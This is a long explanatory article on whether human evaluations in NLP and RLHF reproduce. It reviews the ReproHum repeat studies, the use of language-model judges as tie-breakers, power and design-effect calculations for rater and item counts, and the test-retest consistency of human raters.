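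The raters' limited subject knowledge may explain much of the failure. Florescu and colleagues imply that people who wrote the original paper had also served as its raters. The psychology students judged definitions from fields such as biology and chemistry, and reported spending about three hours each on a task the team had expected to take six. Their agreement on whether a definition contained an error was 0.466 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.59 in the original. Two medical students reached 0.682 on the 174 medical definitions, and two raters with physics training reached 0.790 on the 42 physics definitions. Those definitions may have been easier to judge, but the pattern suggests that fact-checking results from non-experts deserve little confidence.

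#### Reif and Gu

Reif and colleagues asked raters to score how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. The paper gave the results only as a bar chart, so the new team at Charles University in Prague recovered the scores by counting pixels. The order of five of the six systems changed, which is unsurprising because their original scores were all between 85 and 91. But close scores can't explain why the original winner, a paraphrasing system, fell from 90 to 46 and came last. The average CV* of 29.86 falls just inside the medium band, although most of the rankings did not reproduce.

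In Gu's original study, raters compared summaries from MemSum and NeuSum, ranking the better one 1 and the other 2. MemSum won, with an average rank of 1.38 against 1.57. When two labs repeated the study, Dublin City University also found MemSum ahead, by 1.27 to 1.33, but Bielefeld University found NeuSum ahead, by 1.46 to 1.49. Each lab used four raters, and gaps of 0.06 and 0.03 are compatible with no real difference between the systems. The Dublin averages also imply ties in about 40% of comparisons, against about 5% in the other two studies, which may be why Dublin's scores were far from the original's despite the same winner.

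### All 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025

Belz and colleagues list 26 experiments from the three years, 18 of which had been repeated by two labs. With strict CV* cut-offs at 10 and 30, reproducibility was good for 8, medium for 13 and poor for 5. One of the medium results depends on the organisers' guess that someone had accidentally swapped the labels of two systems in a test of synthetic speech. Under that assumption, both repeats matched the original much better, and the CV* was 14.55 instead of 41.08.

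Rankings held up fairly well. In 2024 and 2025, the partner labs reproduced 116 of 154 pairwise rankings, or 75%, counting August under the stricter rule. This can't be compared directly with the 49% of papers that replicated in SCORE, because a ranking can match by chance and does not have to be statistically significant.

Repeats of a study by Feng and colleagues (2021) show that large differences in human ratings tend to replicate more reliably than small ones. The study's main claim was that adding several kinds of annotation to a basic meeting summariser improved it. Lango and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times, with raters of different educational and language backgrounds. In every repeat, raters scored human-written summaries highest and an outside system, HMNet, second. But the differences between the basic summariser and Feng's annotated versions were not statistically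 significant in any repeat, and the order of the annotated versions kept changing.

Some disagreements between labs are harder to explain. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) had crowd workers compare basketball reports written by people, by three neural networks and by a fixed template. The template came last on grammar, coherence and conciseness in the original study and in a repeat by the University of Illinois Chicago, but first on all three in a repeat by Tilburg University. If only one of these labs had repeated the study, readers would have judged the original results reliable or unreliable depending on which lab it was.

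#### What went with stable results

The clearest pattern is that experiments with more raters were more reproducible. Only one of the 14 experiments whose original used at least seven raters, or a larger crowd of unknown size, had a CV* above 23, compared with eight of the other 12. More raters should help because one person's harshness or carelessness then affects the average less. But experiments with many raters also tended to give crowd workers simple tasks, and that simplicity may explain some of the stability. A study of Chinese customer-service summaries got stable results with three raters, with a CV* below 10 on all three qualities tested.

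The evidence for offering raters few options is weaker. Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* under 11 allowed three or fewer answers, but so did 10 of the other 17. Relative judgments, in which raters compare outputs, had an average CV* of 16.35, compared with 23.06 for direct scores. Two very poor results account for that difference, and the median was slightly higher for relative judgments (20.5) than for direct scores (18.2).

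The two least reproducible results came from tasks in which raters counted things, partly because CV* rises when scores are close to zero. For example, raters of the human-written basketball reports originally found an average of 0.07 contradicted facts per sentence, while one repeat found 1.53. Belz and colleagues also report that mentally demanding judgments tend to be less reproducible than simple ones. All of these are correlations in a small and varied set of experiments whose design features were not randomly assigned.

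### Language models as tie-breakers

When two labs disagree, a third group of raters could help settle the matter, but it costs money. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried using language models instead. They took three evaluations from earlier rounds (Feng's, Puduppully and Lapata's, and one about explanations of fact-checks) where one lab had confirmed the original results and another had contradicted them. They gave eight language models the raters' instructions and combined the models into 12 groups, matching the number of raters who had judged each item. They averaged each model's answers over three seeds.

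In all three disagreements, the results from the groups of models matched one another, the original results, and those of the lab that had confirmed them. The pattern was less clear for the grammar of the basketball reports. Huidrom and Belz reasoned that so many evaluations are unlikely to agree by chance, so the one that differed is probably less accurate. They suggested that its raters might have been unusual or that someone had made a coding error.

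For Feng's study, much of this agreement comes from the human-written summaries, which the models scored far above the rest. The models' scores correlate with the original scores at 0.89 to 0.97 when those summaries are included, but only at about 0.2 to 0.6 among the six automatic systems alone. Among those six, the original scores still correlate at about 0.9 with those from the lab that confirmed the study. The models' scores give good reason to doubt the lab that disagreed, whose raters had scored human summaries below those of two automatic systems, but they don't reliably show which automatic system is best.

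The suggested coding errors are also uncertain. Huidrom and Belz thought that the Tilburg analysis might have reversed the signs of its scores. Flipping them back would change the correlation with the original on coherence from -0.57 to 0.57, still well below the Chicago lab's 0.93. It would also give first place to a neural network that no other evaluation ranked first. Rerunning the analysis on Tilburg's raw ratings would be a more direct test for a coding error.

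Belz and colleagues used the same check on three of the 2025 experiments:

- **August:** The models ranked the three systems as the original raters had. There was only one human repeat, however, so the models had the deciding vote between two groups of people.
- **Reif:** The models' scores were closer to the new raters' scores, but their ordering was slightly closer to the original's. The organisers left the question open.
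- **Gu:** The models sided with the original and Dublin, but their average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, so they had barely any preference either.

The method assumes that agreement among models is good evidence about people, which *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives reason to doubt. Three models and three people rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). That consensus was noisy, which limits how high the correlations could go. The models and people did agree on the overall order of the three setups being tested, so models may be more useful for ranking systems, which is how ReproNLP uses them, than for judging single answers.

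A high correlation can also be misleading. *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), a companion paper, reported that models given the raters' instructions correlated better with human evaluations than human judges did. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on European executives' decisions, found the same with a newer model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, but the model scored the best systems too high and the worst too low, which raised the correlation. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that models' scores varied from run to run, in the worst cases almost arbitrarily, although averaging over several runs, as Huidrom and Belz did, should reduce the problem.

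Checking results with language models is an inexpensive way to find those that need a second look. It can't establish what people prefer, because two labs may have recruited people with different preferences. Belz and colleagues similarly warn that disagreement with the models does not mean a lab did poor work.

### How far the results apply to RLHF

Most of the 26 experiments test summarisers, paraphrasers and other specialised systems, from papers published between 2018 and 2022 whose authors had kept their materials. None of the experiments compares chat models trained with RLHF.

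The repeated evaluation closest in format to an RLHF comparison is Liu and colleagues' (2021) test of DExperts, a method of steering a language model as it generates text. Raters saw two passages and said which was more fluent, or that they were equal. The organisers took the most common answer as the result for each pair of systems. On that basis, labs at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Santiago de Compostela each reproduced only two of the four original results.

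Much of the change was in how often raters called a tie. In the comparison with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 40% of the original answers were ties, compared with 23% at Heriot-Watt and 32% at Santiago. Without the ties, DExperts won 50% of the original comparisons with GPT-2 and 51% at each lab. Against the other three systems, leaving out ties changes the winner in only one of the six repeated comparisons. The same ratings can therefore support either the claim that half the results failed or the claim that nearly all held. The Heriot-Watt team ran further tests with a broader group of raters, with the same raters at different times and with a changed definition of fluency. Their report, *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), concludes that the original study had probably collected too few ratings and that the task may have been ambiguous.

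RLHF comparisons have some of the features associated with stable results, since raters usually choose between a few responses. But they are harder than judging whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because a rater may have to weigh accuracy, tone and usefulness in a long answer, with no rule for trading one against another. Gu's experiment, the only one of the 26 in which raters judged overall quality, did not produce a stable winner.

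Most of the repeats tested only the evaluation of finished systems. A small 2024 study by Sasidharan Nair and colleagues, which Belz and Thomson also summarise, tested the effect on training too. New people labelled the sentiment of texts that mixed Malayalam with another language, and the number of texts labelled as having mixed feelings rose from 70 to 144. The team then trained two kinds of classifier on the old labels and on the new ones. The classifiers' scores changed considerably, with average CV* values of 24 and 48, but the more advanced classifier beat the simpler one on both overall measures with either set of labels. New raters in RLHF might likewise change a trained model's scores without changing which training method does better, but a single study of sentiment labels is weak evidence for that.

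## Simulations of how many raters and items are needed

In ReproHum's repeats, experiments with more raters tended to give steadier results, but they differed in too many ways to show how many raters are enough. Researchers can answer that question more directly with a power calculation, in which they assume a difference between two models and work out how large a study must be to detect it.

### From a win rate to a number of comparisons

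Suppose model A's true win rate against model B is p, and a researcher wants 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the comparisons are independent, the study needs about this many:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 194 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes 783. Halving A's lead roughly quadruples the required sample, and detecting a win rate of 51% takes about 19,600 comparisons.

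Comparisons are independent when each one comes from a different rater judging a different item. Hardly any human feedback studies work this way, because recruiting and training raters costs money and researchers want dozens of judgments from each. If model A writes longer answers, a rater who likes long answers will favour it repeatedly. Fifty choices from that rater therefore contain less information about people in general than one choice from each of 50 people.

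Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the required sample:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the within-rater correlation, which is 0 if two choices by the same rater are no more alike than choices by two different raters. With 50 comparisons per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 2,700 comparisons instead of 783.

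Even a correlation of 0.05 allows for sizeable differences between raters. If A wins about half the time overall, raters' personal win rates for A would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so some raters would pick A 40% of the time and others 60%. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. Estimating the real correlation requires data that link each choice to the rater who made it.

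The table shows what it takes to detect a 55% win rate with this correlation.

| Comparisons per rater | Design effect | Total comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 10 | 1.45 | about 1,140 | 114 |
| 50 | 3.45 | about 2,700 | 54 |
| 200 | 10.95 | about 8,570 | 43 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters brings quickly diminishing returns. The study needs at least 40 raters, however many comparisons each one makes. With only 20 raters, even a million comparisons would be equivalent to fewer than 400 independent ones, enough to detect a win rate of about 57% but not 55%.

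### Items are a sample too

People who read that A beats B usually want to know whether A would also win on prompts outside the test. A might win on 100 prompts because those prompts happen to suit it. Asking more raters about the same prompts would confirm the win but would not show that it depended on the choice of prompts. ReproHum's repeats have this limitation because the new raters judged the original outputs.

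The design effect also applies to items, with m as the number of ratings per item and ρ as the correlation between ratings of the same item. When the two models are about evenly matched, ρ equals the chance-corrected agreement between raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed 72.6% of the time, or 0.45 after correcting for chance. If raters comparing two models agreed as often, three ratings on each of 100 items would be worth about 158 independent ratings. Ten ratings per item would be worth fewer than 200 but cost more than three times as much.

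With an equal share of work for each rater and item, both kinds of luck fit into one approximate formula:

$$\text{variance of the win rate} \approx \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{T}$$

N is the number of items, R the number of raters and T the total number of ratings. The V terms measure how much the result varies from item to item, from rater to rater, and for all other reasons. If a team can afford 1,000 ratings from 50 people, T and R are fixed and only N is left to choose. The variance is lowest with 1,000 items and one rating on each. This favours the design that the founding RLHF teams chose for cost reasons, at least for estimating a win rate. However, ρ for items can't be estimated from one rating per item, so a sensible compromise is to collect repeat ratings on a small subset.

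More raters only reduce the uncertainty about the population they come from, and other people's preferences may differ.

### Typical sample sizes in 2019

The formulas become unwieldy when raters use a five-point scale, differ in harshness and rate different numbers of items. Simulation is more flexible. Researchers generate artificial ratings with a known difference between two models, run the planned statistical test on them, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the test detects the difference is the study's power.

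Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, used this method to estimate what typical human evaluations could detect. They first surveyed papers from the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, and found 41 with a total of 117 comparisons in which people had scored a new model and its best existing rival on a rating scale. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 or fewer items and only 18% used more than 200. Most (57%) used three ratings per item, but 34% did not state the number of ratings per item and 28% did not state the total number of raters.

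Papers seldom report how much raters and items vary, so Card and colleagues estimated this from several large datasets, some with up to 20 ratings per item, to simulate such studies realistically. Their simulated raters differed in harshness and in how they responded to each model, and the simulated items differed in quality. Treating all raters as identical could make a study appear to have more statistical power than it does.

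Most of the datasets had high variance. At that level of variance, three raters on each of 100 items reached 80% power only if the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Few improvements to an already good system are that large. Even when variance was low, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

Small studies can also get the direction wrong. If 25 people each make one comparison and A's true win rate is 55%, few such studies would find a significant difference, but about one in 12 of those that did would favour B. Card and colleagues looked for signs that researchers had mainly published favourable results. Smaller studies reported slightly larger differences, as such selection would produce, but the link could be due to chance (p = 0.32).

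The thresholds are approximate because the estimates rest on the large datasets that were available. The survey also covers practice from before RLHF became common, so it provides little information about sample sizes in current chatbot evaluations. The paper's lasting contribution is its simulation method, which a team can run on a laptop in minutes before hiring raters.

### One rating on many items

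Card and colleagues recommended more raters and more items. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and the recommendations from three later sets of simulations appear to conflict.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied machine translation at Google. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, which a formula converted into scores. The data covered 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems on the same 181 documents, though the team shortened some documents for German. For each document, three raters from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese judged every system's translation. The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and checked whether pairs of studies with the same design ranked the systems alike.

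Their measure was stable ranking probability, the share of study pairs in which the second study agrees with the first. The second study agrees only if it puts the same system ahead in every pair of systems where the first study found a significant difference, whether or not its own differences are significant. This test is strict, because one reversal among dozens of system pairs counts as a failure.

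A study too small to find any significant differences passes this measure automatically. This weakness matters less here because some translation systems differed so much that almost every simulated study could distinguish them. In other settings, a researcher would also need to report statistical power.

With the number of ratings fixed, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Differences between documents therefore added more noise than differences between raters. Having the same rater score every system's translation of a document also made rankings much more stable, because a harsh rater then lowers all the systems' scores together. In the German data, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. Pairwise comparisons in RLHF already have this protection.

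Evidence is mixed on whether to divide the work equally among raters. German rankings were more stable when every rater did an equal share, but Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The Chinese raters disagreed more about single documents, with an average rank correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.40 for the German raters. But pairs of Chinese raters agreed more closely on the order of the systems across all the documents both had judged (0.85 compared with 0.69). When raters agree overall but are erratic on single documents, it matters little who does the work, and a rater's errors average out more when that rater judges more documents.

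Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, and training raters to be more consistent. This advice is safer if the result needs to hold for other raters, because all their simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators and often reused the same ratings. A ranking could be stable among those translators but change with a new team. They also compared only one rating with two, and warn that the results may not apply to raters who are not experts.

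### Many ratings on fewer items

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They asked how much data it takes to tell which of two models better matches human ratings of, for example, how toxic a comment is. They used seven datasets, including one of 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. No dataset had enough ratings per item for the experiment, so they fitted a statistical model to the real ratings to generate as many artificial ratings as they needed.

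In each run, the program generated three sets of ratings:

- The human ratings, which served as the standard.
- Model A's ratings, drawn from the same distribution as the human ones, so that A was as good as a model could be.
- Model B's ratings, drawn from a slightly distorted version of that distribution.

The simulation makes A better than B, so a good test should detect the difference. To calculate a p-value, the program also mixed A's and B's ratings and scored the mixture the same way, which showed what chance alone would produce. The team repeated this up to 10,000 times for each combination of number of items and ratings per item.

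When the total number of ratings was fixed, p-values generally fell as the number of ratings per item rose, in some cases up to 100 per item. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, reaching significance on the team's main measure required at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total.

That measure was the distance between the model's average rating of an item and people's average rating. With only three ratings from each, even a perfect model's average will differ from the human average by chance, and this noise can hide the extra error of a slightly worse model. Adding items averages over the noise, but only adding ratings per item makes each item's distance less noisy.

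Homan and colleagues also tried counting the items on which A came closer than B to the human average. This measure benefited more from extra items. Suppose A misses the human average by 0.10 on one item and B misses it by 0.12. If more ratings change A's error to 0.11, A is still closer, so the more precise average does not change the count. A preference win rate is similar in this respect, although it counts people's direct choices and involves no human average.

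The simulation treats every rating as if it came from a different person. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that this is accurate only when a large pool of raters each judge at most one item. The simulation therefore leaves out the clustering that can more than triple the required sample in the example above.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

In May 2026, the same four researchers added the missing clustering in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They resampled real ratings instead of generating artificial ones. Their best source was DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

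They built simulated studies from DICES in two ways. In one, they drew a single set of raters for all conversations, so an unusually strict rater affected the whole study. In the other, they drew new raters for each conversation, so differences in strictness mostly averaged out. As before, model A matched the human raters, while the program randomly altered some of model B's ratings.

When the program altered 30% of B's ratings, both versions detected the difference with 1,000 ratings, using a measure of distance from the spread of human answers. The best design had 40 ratings on each of 25 conversations with new raters each time, and 100 ratings on each of 10 conversations with the same raters throughout. The simulated p-value was also higher with the same raters, at 0.032 rather than 0.020, so ignoring who gave each rating had made the evidence look stronger than it was.

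The jump from 40 to 100 is approximate. Above ten ratings per item, Pandita and colleagues tried only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the true best number could be higher than 100 or well below it. The jump also disappeared when they scored each model by how often its most common answer matched the human raters' most common answer. The best number was then 40 in both cases.

For smaller differences, keeping track of raters mattered much more. When the program altered 20% of B's ratings, the version with new raters needed 25,000 ratings to detect the difference in matching the most common answer. The version with the same raters throughout did not detect it even with 50,000 ratings, the largest number tested.

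The team found a similar pattern in the toxicity data that Homan and colleagues had used, where the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on the most-common-answer measure. Because the team tested only a few totals, the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For the distance measure, the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. That figure is less reliable than the DICES result because each comment had only about five real raters, so the simulation had to draw the same people repeatedly.

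### Why the advice conflicts

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score over many items, which does not require a precise score for each item. Homan and colleagues mainly measured how closely a model matches people on each item, which does require precise item scores. Even Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was best for matching the most common answer in the toxicity data.

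A researcher estimating which chatbot people prefer should therefore usually spend the budget on more prompts, with one rating on most of them. Someone testing whether a reward model captures how people divide over a sensitive question needs many ratings per prompt to measure that division.

The simulations also compare different kinds of models. Riley and colleagues used real translation systems, which do better on some documents than others, so the choice of documents matters. In the other two simulations, model B is a copy of A with distortion spread randomly over the items, so any handful of items would show B's weakness about equally well. With real chatbots, one may be better at code and worse at poetry, and a test of 10 conversations could easily favour either. The best design in the DICES simulation therefore probably has too few items for comparing real models.

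The recommended total number of ratings varies even more than the designs. Pandita and colleagues report that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough in another of their earlier simulations, which also did not track raters, while Homan and colleagues suggested 25,000 to 50,000. Much of this variation depends on how bad the researchers made model B. A team planning a study should decide on the smallest difference that would matter to it and run its own simulation rather than use a total from someone else's.

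The findings on rater identity do not really conflict. Spreading items across raters without controlling who judges what makes rankings less stable, and ignoring repeated judgments by the same people makes results look more certain than they are. Both problems are easy to address if researchers record an anonymous code for each rater. Many public datasets omit these codes, which is why Pandita and colleagues had so few datasets to work with.

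### A small benchmark in 2026

Small samples still limit AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited 10 safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four raters independently scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

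The team built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one rater had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgments. Models had to pick the proposal that the rater preferred. Limiting each proposal to 10 appearances left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model would be:

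$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} = 0.60 \pm 0.10$$

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. The human figure comes from 85 pairs and has an interval of roughly 68% to 86%. The experts were probably better than the model, but by how much is very uncertain. Baig and colleagues give intervals of about 10 points either way and warn against reading much into the order of the models.

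The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs are not independent. They involve only 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. If the overlap halved the effective sample, the interval would widen to between 46% and 74%. The 10 raters are also a small sample, and each correct answer is based on only one rater's scores.

Choosing the best of the 19 models tested adds another problem, because if all of them had been guessing independently on 92 pairs, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored 60% or more. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a separate format where it scored one proposal at a time. But both formats used the same 92 pairs, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

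The evidence about the raters is also thin. Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only strong-confidence judgments, raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. But across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, so discussion alone did not produce the rise. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but chance could easily explain that difference because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Keeping only comparisons with large score gaps raised agreement further, but excluded the close decisions that make judging research difficult.

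A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the raters in *TASTE* had only about 10 minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. Hasty judgments would lower agreement among the experts and make their preferences harder for any model to predict, and adding more pairs would not fix that.

Testing more models on the same 92 pairs would not narrow the uncertainty about any one model. A model that truly matched the experts 60% of the time would score significantly above chance on 92 independent pairs only about 47% of the time. Raising that 47% to 80% would take 194 independent pairs, more than twice as many as the benchmark contains.

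## Testing whether raters hold stable preferences

To find out whether raters would make the same choice again, researchers have to put the same question to the same rater twice. The share of matching answers is the rater's test-retest consistency. A larger sample can't measure this consistency, though it does give a more precise estimate of what raters choose.

Few language researchers check whether each rater's answers stay consistent. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched a repository of more than 80,000 NLP papers and found only 56 that reported such a check, more than half of them about machine translation. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed 10 people with experience of annotation projects, and reported that most teams rely on agreement between raters instead. But low agreement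 doesn't show whether raters hold stable but different views or each give inconsistent answers.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Social scientists have two main explanations for why people waver in their choices. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both to RLHF and argue that many of the choices it relies on are not genuine preferences.

The older explanation comes from Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

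The other explanation, which Paul Slovic set out in 1995, is that people construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Small changes in the question can therefore change the answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A rater judging a cautious reply to a medical question might think first of safety on one day and of usefulness on another. Both judgments would reflect something the rater cares about, unlike a non-attitude.

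### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose a rater picks response A over B with probability p on each occasion and doesn't remember the earlier answer. The chance that two answers match is:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A rater who picks A 80% of the time therefore gives matching answers 68% of the time.

A second rater with exactly the same leaning would also match the first 68% of the time. Raters who lean in different directions would match less often. So if each person wavers independently, raters from one pool can't, on average, agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) likewise states that low self-agreement reduces both agreement between raters and accuracy against a known standard.

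How consistently raters repeat their own choices limits how closely a replication can match the original results item by item. For older studies that never asked raters the same question twice, agreement between raters gives a rough minimum for this consistency. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so they would presumably have repeated their own choices at least that often.

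Win rates can be reproducible even when raters often disagree. If every rater independently has a 60% chance of picking A on each item, two raters will agree on only about 52% of items, but two studies with thousands of these choices will both find a win rate close to 60%.

Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurate a reward model can be, but repeating each comparison once isn't enough to determine that limit. Consistency of 68% could mean that raters favour one response 80% of the time on every item, in which case a perfect reward model would predict 80% of choices. It could also mean that raters have fixed preferences on 36% of items and guess on the rest, in which case the best possible accuracy would be 68%.

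### Asking the same question twice

Abercrombie and colleagues gave crowd workers four labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and called them back two weeks later. The 16 people who completed both rounds repeated 74.2% of their labels and agreed with one another on 66.7%. They therefore disagreed with their own earlier labels 26% of the time, more than three-quarters as often as they disagreed with one another (33%).

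Individual raters' consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain the inconsistency. However, the researchers chose these texts because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so consistency would probably be higher on ordinary texts.

The test closest to RLHF is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, 10 of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

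The 68% match rate looks low, because the researchers had picked pairs of responses with substantial differences and the questions were familiar. But participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a mismatch, so not every mismatch was a reversal. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17).

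The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose choices were not in its training data. People repeated their own choices on such pairs 73.9% of the time, so the model may have little room to improve. However, the limit could be as high as about 85% if raters are equally inconsistent on every pair.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs.

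In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. These participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but completed too few sessions, so the 404 were probably more conscientious than average.

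People depart from their usual answer less often than their answers differ between two occasions. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions 68% of the time. The table converts the kidney results to approximate matching rates, using the reported spread between participants for Boerstler and colleagues and a minimum for Keswani and colleagues.

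| Study | Judgment | Raters | Time between answers | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for disputed texts | 16 | Two weeks | 74% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred chatbot response | 10 | Three days | 68% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Who should get a kidney | 82 | Within two weeks | 98% on clear cases, 80–83% on controversial ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | Who should get a kidney | 404 | Within two weeks | At least 89% on the most stable pair, at least 68% on the least stable |

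These studies suggest that raters repeat roughly 70% to 80% of difficult judgments and nearly all easy ones. The figure for chatbot responses comes from only 10 people, so it is the one that most needs replication.

Some studies that appear to measure self-consistency don't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a "human consistency baseline" for comparisons shown in both orders, but the researchers gave the two orders to different people. The result therefore combines inconsistency within individual raters with differences between raters.

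#### Real changes of mind

Some changes in people's answers are more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, which random wavering alone would not produce. Some participants had simplified their approach by weighing fewer facts about the patients. A developer might want to learn from a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by fatigue, and can't tell which has happened from the choices alone.

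*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) contains a clearer case of raters changing together. Two raters scored how subjective 250 texts were, then scored them again. One rater's first and second scores correlated at only 0.58 and the other's at only 0.42, but the two raters' second-round scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Raters changing their scores independently can't produce that pattern, so the two had probably moved toward a shared understanding of the task.

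Consistency also varies with the kind of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. Different raters agreed only modestly on overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373), so these raters seem to have had stable but different standards. But the repeat test was lenient, because random scores would be within one point of each other about half the time.

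Factual judgments can be unstable too. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had experts mark errors in AI-written descriptions of videos, then mark 90 of them again. Chance-corrected self-agreement in the Italian data was 0.66 for unnatural English phrasing but only 0.19 for missing names. Inconsistency in marking missing names is more likely to reflect lapses of attention than unsettled preferences.

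### Inconsistency in two human feedback datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two datasets that other researchers had collected. PRISM contains conversations with chatbots in which people scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed as a test-retest study, so the team searched for similar items that the same person had scored. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

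By this measure, 36% of the similar pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main results give 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, while an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933, or 55%, at the same similarity threshold. These rates can't both describe the same set of pairs. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts or responses differed, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

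For the strictest test, the team selected 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is strong evidence that raters sometimes score identical responses inconsistently, but it doesn't show how often, because the team didn't report how many identical pairs received similar scores.

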